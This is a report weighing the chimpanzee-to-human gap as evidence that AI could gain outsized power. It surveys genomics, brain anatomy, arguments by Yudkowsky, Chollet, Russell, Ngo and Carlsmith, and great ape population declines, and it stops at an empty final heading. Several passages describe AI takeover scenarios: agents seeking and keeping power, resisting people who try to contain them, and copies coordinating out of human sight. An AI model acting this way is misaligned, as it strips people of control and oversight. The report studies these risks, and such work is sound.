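# The chimpanzee-to-human gap as evidence that small cognitive gains bring great power

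## The argument and the facts it starts from

Chimpanzees and humans are closely related, but humans have far more power. People clear the forests where chimpanzees live and also create the laws and reserves that protect some of them, so the survival of wild chimpanzees depends mostly on human decisions. Chimpanzees have no comparable effect on humans. In the chimpanzee-human argument, some writers on artificial intelligence treat this contrast as evidence about machines. They reason that the two species have similar brains and mostly similar DNA, yet one holds nearly all the power, so a small biological difference can bring a vast difference in power. They conclude that a further small gain in intelligence, from humans to an AI system, could do so again.

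In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives a short version of the argument. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. Humans should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves, just as chimpanzees should have been careful about building humans if they had been given the choice. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

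### The two species

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, now extinct, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since. Chimpanzees are therefore relatives of humans, not ancestors. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, calls them and bonobos "our closest living cousins". Even specialists can get this wrong, as when Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, calls the two species "our closest ancestors". The distinction matters here because humans made their gains relative to the common ancestor, for which the living chimpanzee is only a stand-in.

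Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost from end to end. Their paper, *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, provides the most complete genetic evidence on when humans and chimpanzees split, and dates the split to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. An earlier study, *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, dates it to about 7 million years ago.

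Most of the growth in brain size since then seems to have happened on the human side. *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early member of the human line, had a brain of about 413 cubic centimetres, close to the size of a chimpanzee's today. *Homo erectus* had 900 to 1,041, and modern humans average about 1,350. The table compares living chimpanzees with living humans. Its figures are Pittella's, except for the whole-brain neuron counts. The chimpanzee estimate is from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the human range is from Goriely (2024), who argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify the usual figure of 86 billion.

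| Measure | Chimpanzee | Human | Human figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight | 390 g | 1,400 g | 3.6 |
| Brain as a share of body weight | 0.7% | 2% | about 3 |
| Brain's share of the body's energy use at rest | 9–13% | 19–27% | 1.5–3 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 7.4 billion | 10.2–21 billion | 1.4–2.8 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion | 61–99 billion | 2.2–3.5 |

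The difference in brain weight is well established. Among 1,130 human brains, the lightest weighed 900 grams, about twice as much as the heaviest brain in a group of 42 captive chimpanzees. The counts of cortical neurons are much less certain. The chimpanzee count comes from a single female, and the human average depends on whether researchers count cells in thin slices of tissue or dissolve the tissue and count what is left. On the lowest human average, people have only about 40 percent more cortical neurons than that chimpanzee.

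Lancaster puts the number of cortical neurons in humans at roughly twice that in other great apes, or about 8 billion more. The cortex is otherwise organized in much the same way, with the same layers, and a single-cell survey that Lancaster cites found no type of human neuron that is absent from all other primates. But human neurons branch more, and by Lancaster's figures each has about four times as many dendritic spines, the small swellings where a neuron receives signals. Together, the extra neurons and the extra connections per neuron add roughly 14 trillion synapses. Lancaster considers it still unclear how much of human intelligence these differences explain.

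Humans and chimpanzees share 98 to 99 percent of their DNA if geneticists count matching letters only within the stretches where the two genomes line up. In Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*, the geneticist David Haussler compares this to setting a very long novel beside a slightly edited version of it. The figure depends on the method. According to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, the first estimates of a 1 percent difference covered only the DNA that codes for proteins; the near-complete chimpanzee genome of 2005 gave 1.23 percent for single letters, and insertions and deletions added about 3 percent more. *MUMmer4*, which describes a program for aligning genomes, matched up 16 percent more sequence using newer versions of both genomes and found a difference of 1.93 percent.

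The complete ape genomes of 2025 added a much larger number to this list. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either failed to align with another or did not match it one to one. That range covers all the apes they compared, and part of it reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. For humans and chimpanzees, The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) gives about 85 percent as the share that aligns base by base, and explains that the "15 percent difference" people cite is the remainder. This figure is compatible with the older one because it measures how much of the genome has no exact counterpart, while the older one measures how many bases differ where there is a counterpart.

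The size of the genetic difference between two species doesn't measure how much their minds differ. Yoo and colleagues found 462.5 million letters of satellite DNA, a kind of repetitive sequence, in gorillas and 159.2 million in Bornean orangutans, though the two apes have broadly similar abilities. A small genetic difference may also change cognition greatly.

### Six premises

*Power* is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims for, including outcomes for others who would resist them. *Returns to intelligence* are the extra power or achievement that a given gain in cognitive ability yields. *Headroom* is how far cognitive ability could usefully rise above the human level. This report uses *intelligence* loosely, as Carlsmith does, to mean the cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering.

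Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The biological difference between chimpanzees and humans is small.
2. The difference in power between them is vast.
3. Cognition explains the difference in power.
4. Returns to intelligence continue above the human level.
5. AI could make a gain over humans comparable to the human gain over chimpanzees.
6. Such an AI would use its power in ways that humans could not prevent.

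Biologists and anthropologists can test premises 1 to 3, which are about the past. Premises 4 to 6 are about machines, and applying the evolutionary record to them requires extrapolation. A person could accept the first three without accepting the last three.

Carlsmith questions several of these steps. He notes that human control over other species has limits, which weakens the claim of vast power. He also finds it debatable whether intelligence, even together with accumulated culture and technology, best explains the control that humans do have. And chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. This counts against any general rule that the more intelligent species controls the less intelligent one. At a minimum, gains in intelligence must have brought far greater returns in power from ape to human than from mouse to ape, and a defender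 of premise 4 then needs a reason to expect such large returns to continue.

Carlsmith considers the doubt about premise 6 more important. Humans will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Carlsmith adds that whether this control will be good enough is a substantial further question.

### Three conclusions

Writers draw at least three different conclusions from the comparison, often in the same breath.

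One claim in the argument is that cognitive ability can go far beyond the human level. Comparing humans with chimpanzees provides little evidence for this, because chimpanzees are below that level. The variation between species does suggest that human ability is not a natural limit, but the physical evidence is better. Carlsmith points out that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip cycles about two billion times, and that the brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull.

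Another conclusion is that small gains in ability bring great power. This claim about returns can be false even if there is enormous headroom above human ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a position he rejects, the "intelligence fizzle", on which each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing power. Machines might then outthink people but gain little power from it. Returns could also be steep but run out just above the level of the best human minds. The chimpanzee comparison bears most directly on the claim about returns, because it appears to supply a ratio of power to ability.

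The last claim is that AI will quickly cross the human range, the span between the least and most capable people. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes the argument that because humans became much more capable within a few million years of splitting from the chimpanzee line, which was very fast compared with earlier progress, AI may also begin to improve very fast at some point. This argument is about speed and doesn't establish how much power each gain would bring, since an AI could cross the human range in a month and gain little power, or take thirty years and still become dominant.

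### What "small" refers to

Premise 1 sounds like a plain fact, but "small" has at least four meanings in this debate, and the argument changes with each.

If it refers to *genes*, the premise is true on the letter-by-letter count, though 1.23 percent of a genome of about three billion letters is still tens of millions of differences. That count cannot show that the change in the brain was small. Libé-Philippot (2025), in *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, reviews work on SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C, two gene copies that humans have and other apes lack. These genes slow the maturing of synapses, which takes 5 to 10 years in people and months in macaques. When researchers reduced the genes' activity in human neurons transplanted into mice, the neurons reached the synapse density normal in a child of five to ten within 18 months. When they made mouse neurons produce large amounts of the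 human versions, the cortex became better connected and the mice learned better. Two genes can therefore have large effects, but because an AI has no genome, it is hard to see what follows for machines.

*Anatomy* connects the argument to AI more naturally. The human brain is three to four times as heavy as the chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, so it resembles a larger version of an existing computer system, which developers can build. But size may be the smaller part of the change. Yudkowsky, who defends the argument, thinks humans and chimpanzees differ mostly in their brains' algorithms, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have needed much less time if a larger brain were enough.

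"Small" can also refer to *design effort*, or how much work evolution had to do. The economist Robin Hanson dates the first animal brains to 600 million years ago, and the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split are about a hundredth of that time. The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a reply by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who accepts that the step may have been easy but draws the opposite conclusion. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at all three could have gone unmade for a long time. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so Christiano expects AI to become useful much more smoothly. The post gives only even odds that such simple changes to chimpanzees exist.

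The remaining sense is *performance*, meaning how far apart individual chimpanzees and humans are in what they can learn, remember and work out. The conclusion about small gains depends on this sense, because returns to intelligence are returns on ability, not on DNA or brain tissue. Yet the familiar biological figures give the least support for a small gap in this sense. Suppose that a slight genetic change produced a huge improvement in thinking, which in turn produced huge power. Then the returns to intelligence could be quite ordinary, and anyone who argued from "98 percent the same" to "a slightly smarter AI would dominate" would have changed the meaning of "small" from a small genetic difference to a small difference in ability.

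### Five positions

The people who dispute the argument mostly agree that humans hold vastly more power than chimpanzees. They divide over the other premises.

Yudkowsky, who thinks that better brains bring disproportionate power, accepts all six premises, but he adds that whether a powerful AI turns out well or badly depends on its goals. The gorilla problem, which relies on fewer premises, is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's name for the question of whether humans can keep control over machines more intelligent than themselves. It assumes that cognition brought human power and that AI could surpass human cognition. It does not depend on the biological difference being small, and it leaves open whether humans could prevent the AI from using its power against them.

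Those who credit accumulated culture deny premise 3 in its usual form. They hold that human power came from knowledge that people inherit and add to over generations, and that the individual brain explains much less of it. In support, Carlsmith cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's point that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Those who believe in a one-time threshold can accept premises 1 to 3 and deny premise 4, at least for returns on the same scale. On their view, humans crossed a threshold, such as gaining language, and nobody can get the benefit of crossing it again. The two views are compatible, because the ability to accumulate knowledge is a leading candidate for the threshold.

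The fifth position is that humans with AI tools are not in the situation chimpanzees were in. Someone who holds it can accept the whole evolutionary story but disputes premise 6 and, in part, premise 5, because people who use AI become more capable as AI improves, and a rogue system would have to outmatch people equipped with AI rather than the unaided human brain.

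## The case that better brains bring disproportionate power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended the chimpanzee-human argument since the late 2000s. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he describes the world of five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species was winning. The ancestors of humans had none of these weapons. They would have seemed harmless to anyone who judged them by their bodies, which could not break a tree or melt metal. Yet their descendants made steel, altered DNA and walked on the Moon. When people object that intelligence is no match for a gun, Yudkowsky replies that they talk "as if guns had grown on trees", when in fact human intelligence produced them.

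A story like this can show that something surprising happened, but not why. Yudkowsky claimed little more for another version, the 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, in which a believer and a sceptic discuss what the first humans might achieve. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of the human genome, so they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that returns on brain complexity might be discontinuous. For example, learning could compound during childhood, or the lack of a single part could hold a mind back. The believer cannot tell which explanation is right. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the comparison mainly serves to counter absurdity bias, the tendency to reject an idea because it sounds ridiculous. He presents his evidence about how much power a better brain brings in the 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

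### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase from his 28 October 2008 post of the same name.

*Optimization* is steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could steer a chess game towards positions in which it had won, even as Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Fewer outcomes qualify when the required ranking is higher, so a stronger optimizer can hit a narrower target.

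Human intelligence is *cross-domain*, unlike that of animals with a single impressive skill. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue was like the bee because it could only play chess.

The word *efficient* distinguishes human engineers from natural selection, which also works across domains and produced both the bee and the beaver, but is extremely slow. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. To compare two intelligences, one therefore has to divide what each achieves by the resources it uses.

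Dividing by resources matters because steering the future towards preferred outcomes is almost the same thing as having power. If intelligence were simply optimization, "more intelligence brings more power" would be true by definition, and no fact about chimpanzees could count for or against it. Dividing by resources separates intelligence from power. A dictator with a large army steers a great deal of the future, but needs the army to do it. Yudkowsky does not want the case to depend on a definition. When he asks how fast AI could improve itself, he accepts a looser description of intelligence as whatever comes out of brains that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns.

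### Four times the cortex

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that human intelligence brings more than four times the benefit of chimpanzee intelligence, at least in many of the ways that matter. The human cortex has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, is about six times as large. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the benefit grew at least in proportion to the size of the cortex.

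In a footnote, he warns that the obvious conclusion about hardware scaling is oversimplified and "would be relevantly wrong", because the brain's algorithms changed along with its size. Chess programs show how misleading a comparison of hardware alone can be. By his figures, Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power.

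The anatomical figures are partly right. Fourfold is roughly correct for size, since Pittella's brain weights give a ratio of 3.6. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* gives a similar ratio for area, saying that a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimpanzee's only one. But fourfold is too high for cells, because humans have only 1.4 to 2.8 times as many cortical neurons, depending on whose counts one uses. The sixfold figure for the prefrontal cortex is less certain. Combined with the fourfold figure for the whole cortex, it implies that the prefrontal share of the cortex is 1.5 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky gives no source for this, and anatomists disagree about how unusual the human share is, partly because they draw the region's border in different places.

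A larger problem is that "real-world return" has no unit. The human-to-chimpanzee ratio is infinite for trips to the Moon, since chimpanzees have made none, but it might be below one for the food an adult can gather alone in a forest. "More than four" is a safe lower limit for the measures Yudkowsky has in mind, but it can't be used to calculate the return from the next doubling of the cortex.

### What the growth of the brain shows

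In Section 3.1 of the paper, Yudkowsky avoids this problem by considering how much energy the brain uses. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. He reasons that natural selection shifts energy between organs until the last unit brings about the same benefit in each. If a little more energy for the immune system added more surviving offspring than the same energy for the brain, animals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems would spread.

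If a mutation let the brain do the same work for 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20, its effect on brain size would depend on whether extra thinking was still useful. A hunter who could already outwit every deer would gain nothing by thinking harder, so selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work. In the human line, however, the brain grew as its algorithms improved. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption of it. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that further thinking still brought benefits.

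The energy budget grew, whereas the inference assumes that it stayed roughly fixed. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) reproduces a comparison by Doug Jones in which humans use more energy than the other great apes, even after adjustment for body mass. An animal with more energy can support a larger brain without any rise in returns. But the brain's share of resting energy use is about twice as large in humans as in chimpanzees. A bigger budget alone does not explain why so much more of it went to one organ, so Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds in a weaker form.

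It is a conclusion about offspring, however. Yudkowsky separates the *cognitive return* on brain size, which is how much better a larger brain thinks, from the *fitness return* on cognition, which is how many more descendants better thinking brings. Brain growth is evidence about the two multiplied together:

fitness gained per unit of brain = (fitness gained per unit of cognition) × (cognition gained per unit of brain)

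The two can come apart. John von Neumann, the mathematician whom Yudkowsky uses as his example of the most intelligent human, had one child.

Rising fitness returns are compatible with rising returns in power but do not establish them, and section 3.1 does not supply the missing step. If early humans gained offspring mainly by outwitting one another, each improvement would have helped its owner against rivals, and brains would have kept growing without giving the species more control over its surroundings. The sceptic in *Surprised by Brains* raises a version of this objection, suggesting that sexual selection drove the growth. Yudkowsky himself describes human brains as "mostly adapted to modeling and outwitting other humans".

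Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today. The danger of large heads in childbirth might have stopped further growth, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. Yudkowsky concludes that selection has not pushed strongly for larger brains in recent evolution. This limits how much larger brains could have increased reproductive fitness, but the cognitive gain could still be large, since a person with a much larger brain might think far better and have no more children than anyone else.

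Differences among living people add little to this case. Brain size and measured IQ correlate at about 0.3, so size accounts for about 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in IQ. Some of that may come from childhood nutrition or parasites, which can affect both. People whose brains are 25 percent larger than average are not superintelligent, so an increase of that size is not enough by itself. Von Neumann's brain was not twice the average size, yet he did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that factors other than size can greatly raise output, not as evidence that small increases in size bring enormous returns.

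Section 3.1 provides evidence against the "intelligence fizzle", in which further gains in intelligence require exponentially more hardware. Brains grew only about threefold between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, so nothing like a hundredfold increase was necessary. Hardware and algorithms may also have raised each other's value. Yudkowsky compares a better algorithm in a bigger brain to a $1 million innovation that improves a company's processes by 1 percent, which is well worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one.

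In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian considers it very likely that adding more brain cells brings diminishing returns, and the article names energy use as the most obvious drawback of size. His claim is about adding cells alone, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's, which is about adding cells to a brain whose design was also improving.

### Chollet's objection

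François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against a link between brains and power in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

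Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it irrelevant, because most possible problems contain no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns.

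He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. After four heads and no tails, the chance of tails is 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the chance of heads is about 2/3. A fixed rule that always gives heads 73 percent is the best rule for a coin with exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule does almost as well after a couple of hundred tosses and can also learn any other bias. A person is more general still, because a person will notice when heads and tails alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot represent. Generality in this sense comes in degrees, and humans have much more of it than octopuses, which is how humans managed to work on the Moon.

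The example supports a rough ordering of minds that are far apart, but it doesn't place every mind on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assumptions about performance on other kinds. If an AI system is brilliant at some things and poor at others, there may be no definite answer to whether it is as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

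Chollet next claims that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might die within days, and children who grow up without human company never learn to speak. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that children have practically always had other people around them, so the lack of a human brain that can develop alone shows only that there was no pressure to evolve one, not that such a brain is impossible. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself and surpassed all human players in three days, whereas human masters depend on centuries of accumulated play. The example is a good answer to the claim that every mind needs a culture to learn from. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can produce all the experience it needs. To govern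 a country or run a laboratory, an AI would have to learn much of what it needed from people and experiments.

Chollet also argues that most of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions, so a better brain would change little by itself. Yudkowsky parodies this by arguing that a chimpanzee is just one part of an ecology, so no "superchimp" could expand faster than the supply of chimpanzee food. He adds that every human has to learn from the beginning, while an AI could copy knowledge directly.

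Finally, Chollet argues that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would "take over the world", and they do not. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees that intelligence alone has seldom given anyone great influence, and mentions the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he rejects Chollet's view that scientific progress is linear, because scientists use their discoveries to build better tools for making discoveries. He also thinks that a simulated population of average humans would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one, so on his view a machine could bring great power without being cleverer than a person.

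Yudkowsky replies that even exceptional people differ little from the average. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and sexual reproduction prevents any one person from having a whole new mental ability. If an adaptation needs ten parts and each occurs in half the population, only about one person in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) will have all ten, which is too few for selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal within a species, and differences between people are poor evidence of what a different design could do.

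### How far the reply reaches

Many of these answers apply the same test. Anyone who argues against minds far more capable than humans has to explain why the argument does not also rule out humans, who are far more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet writes that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky points out that this was just as true when ape brains were evolving into human ones. It would also have been a mistake to infer that no primate could ever build rockets because the smartest chimpanzees do not.

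The test works very well against claims that AI cannot surpass humans. If a limitation applied to chimpanzees and humans surpassed them anyway, it cannot be what stops an AI from surpassing humans. Chollet's claim about civilization is harder to refute, because he can accept that humans far outdo chimpanzees but attribute this to accumulated tools and knowledge, which chimpanzees lack, rather than to human brains alone.

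The test also does not show how large the next gain would be. Suppose the step from chimpanzee to human multiplied power a millionfold. Someone who predicted that an equal step beyond humans would only double it could pass Yudkowsky's test easily, and so could someone who predicted another millionfold gain. Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise. He writes that his reply is about the validity of Chollet's arguments and does not make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

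The positive reasons to expect more come from the 2013 paper. Yudkowsky argues there that human thinking is poorly designed, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads and chess players rely on visual systems that evolved to spot tigers. He also sees no reason why the difficulty of building better minds should rise sharply just above the human level. These are good arguments that minds could be better than ours, but they bear less directly on power, because a machine that never made a reasoning error might still have to wait for experiments or for people to agree to its plans.

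The forum discussion *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* questions why anyone should be confident that diminishing returns begin only far above the best human minds. It also offers a possible answer, which is that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen a chain of reasoning. Someone who needs a 90 percent chance of getting every step right can take about 10 steps with 99 percent accuracy per step, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. With 99.9 percent accuracy they can take about 105, so an improvement of less than one percentage point allows a plan ten times as long. This is a plausible way for a slight cognitive advantage to bring a disproportionate return, but it assumes that one mistake ruins the whole plan. People who can notice and correct their errors lose much less by being slightly less accurate.

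### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, brought the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", covers what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence, according to *Resources for Chapter 1* on the book's website. The central inference, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence would take their place.

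A more recent account, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* in the online supplement, describes intelligence as the work of *prediction* and *steering*. It compares the word "intelligence" to "engine", which covers both rockets and hamster wheels because of what they do, not how they are built. The stock market predicts company prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers a board towards checkmate. Good predictors tend to agree because predictions have an objective standard, but steering has no such standard, so two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides.

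*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, updates the example of the bee and the beaver. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but humans have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed, though natural selection never prepared them for the deep ocean. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore judge a mind's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. Someone who memorizes the route to each shop may drive those routes faster than someone who studies a map of the town, but only the second person can find a new address. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no mature formal theory of generality exists and that they cannot quantify it. Without such a measure, nobody can work out how large an advance over humans would match the human advance over chimpanzees.

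The book's conclusion does not depend entirely on that advance. According to AI Frontiers, the authors think that even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without rest. This part of the case rests on numbers, speed and coordination, so it would hold even if better brains brought only ordinary gains in power.

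The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) raises an objection to the book's central inference in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay that is not about the book. He argues that anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains has defined power instead, and would have to call Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, he argues, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. They are powerful because many others accept their authority and cooperate with them.

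Yudkowsky's older definition can account for Stalin, who need not have been an efficient optimizer because he commanded the resources of a huge state. But this explanation concedes much of Patel's point, because it makes power depend on resources and authority as well as intelligence. Patel does think that intelligence matters greatly for groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with how well a nation does. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

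Patel's distinction does not refute the chimpanzee-human argument, because that argument compares two species, but it does change what one should expect from AI. Patel predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and thinks this more likely than a single AI outwitting the world. One commenter on the essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could pursue a shared goal in ways that people might not be able to detect or stop. If so, AI systems could cooperate on a large scale without first winning the trust that human leaders depend on.

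## The gorilla problem and what happened to the great apes

Yudkowsky's case depends on how much power a better brain brings. A more modest version of the chimpanzee-human argument is only that once a much more capable species exists, the less capable one may no longer decide its own future, whether the gap took a year or several million years to open. This version requires no estimate of how much power a cognitive gain brings and no claim about how fast AI will improve.

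The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that if people build machines that surpass humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. He added that humans have one advantage, which is that they build the machines.

Stuart Russell presented the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Russell supposes that gorillas, if they could comment, would be very unhappy with the result, because they have no future beyond the one that people allow them. He asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* points out that Russell's claim is much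 weaker than the ones Bostrom concentrates on. Russell assumes only that technology keeps advancing until AI is smarter than people. He does not assume a very fast takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Russell also uses apes to answer the writer Kevin Kelly, who calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, Russell writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. The reply also partly answers the objection that AI will be brilliant at some things and poor at others. An AI could be worse than people at many tasks and still take control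 if it was better at the tasks that control depends on.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the "second species argument" in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). It holds that intelligence lets humans run complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. AI systems will eventually outperform people at the tasks that maintain this control. If their goals don't lead them to obey people, humanity could become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo divides the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future. The history of the apes is some evidence for the last claim, but not about whether an AI will have goals or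 what they will be.

Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight" and uses it only as background. His own argument starts from agency, the pursuit of objectives guided by a model of the world. He argues that human agency has transformed the planet, so creating agents with much more of it is "playing with fire", and he thinks the same caution would apply to a new biological species. He then adds a hypothesis that is not part of the comparison, that an agent that plans well will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps it achieve its other objectives. Unlike a melted-down nuclear reactor, a power-seeking agent would try to defeat the people cleaning up the damage. One can take this argument seriously and still expect things to go well. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about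 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent.

### How many apes are left

Great ape population numbers indicate what depending on a more powerful species has meant in practice. The most recent estimates come from many surveys of different ages. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025) gives the total for chimpanzees, and *Apes Overview* gives a minimum for bonobos, based on only 30 percent of their historic range. The count of western lowland gorillas comes from a very large survey described in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Gorillas and chimpanzees*, and *African great ape populations by range country* estimates the further decline to 2018. The figure for Grauer's gorilla comes from Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), and the figure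 for the mountain gorilla comes from Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population*.

The number of Bornean orangutans comes from a Korean journalist's article, *멸종 위기 '오랑우탄'…다음은 우리일 수 있다* (정, 2026). Indonesia's forestry ministry counted the other two orangutan species between 2021 and 2023, according to Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). The trend for those two comes from Gunawan's *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says* (2026).

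| Ape | Latest estimate | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | fewer than 460,000 | down from 1–2 million historically |
| Bonobo | at least 15,000–20,000 | falling |
| Western lowland gorilla | more than 360,000 (2013) | falling 2.7% a year; probably 13% lower by the end of 2018 |
| Grauer's gorilla | fewer than 7,000 | down about 60% in 20 years |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s |
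| Bornean orangutan | about 104,700 | more than 100,000 lost from 1999 to 2015 |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 | down nearly 20% |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 | down nearly 20% |

Some populations have declined more steeply than the totals for whole species show. The western chimpanzee, one of four subspecies, declined by 80 percent between 1990 and 2014, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, and has vanished from three of the eleven countries where it used to live. Wessling and colleagues cite a prediction that chimpanzees as a whole will decline by more than half over the next 75 years. A 2018 report for the body that regulates international wildlife trade found that every great ape subspecies except the mountain gorilla was declining, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018*. Only about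 one great ape in a thousand is a mountain gorilla, based on the figures in the table.

The great apes' decline has been slow by the standards of the debate about AI. The western lowland gorilla population is falling by 2.7 percent a year, a rate at which it takes about 25 years to halve. A species can lose most of its population to a more powerful one without any sudden event, so the gorilla problem does not depend on a fast takeoff.

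### Harm without hostility

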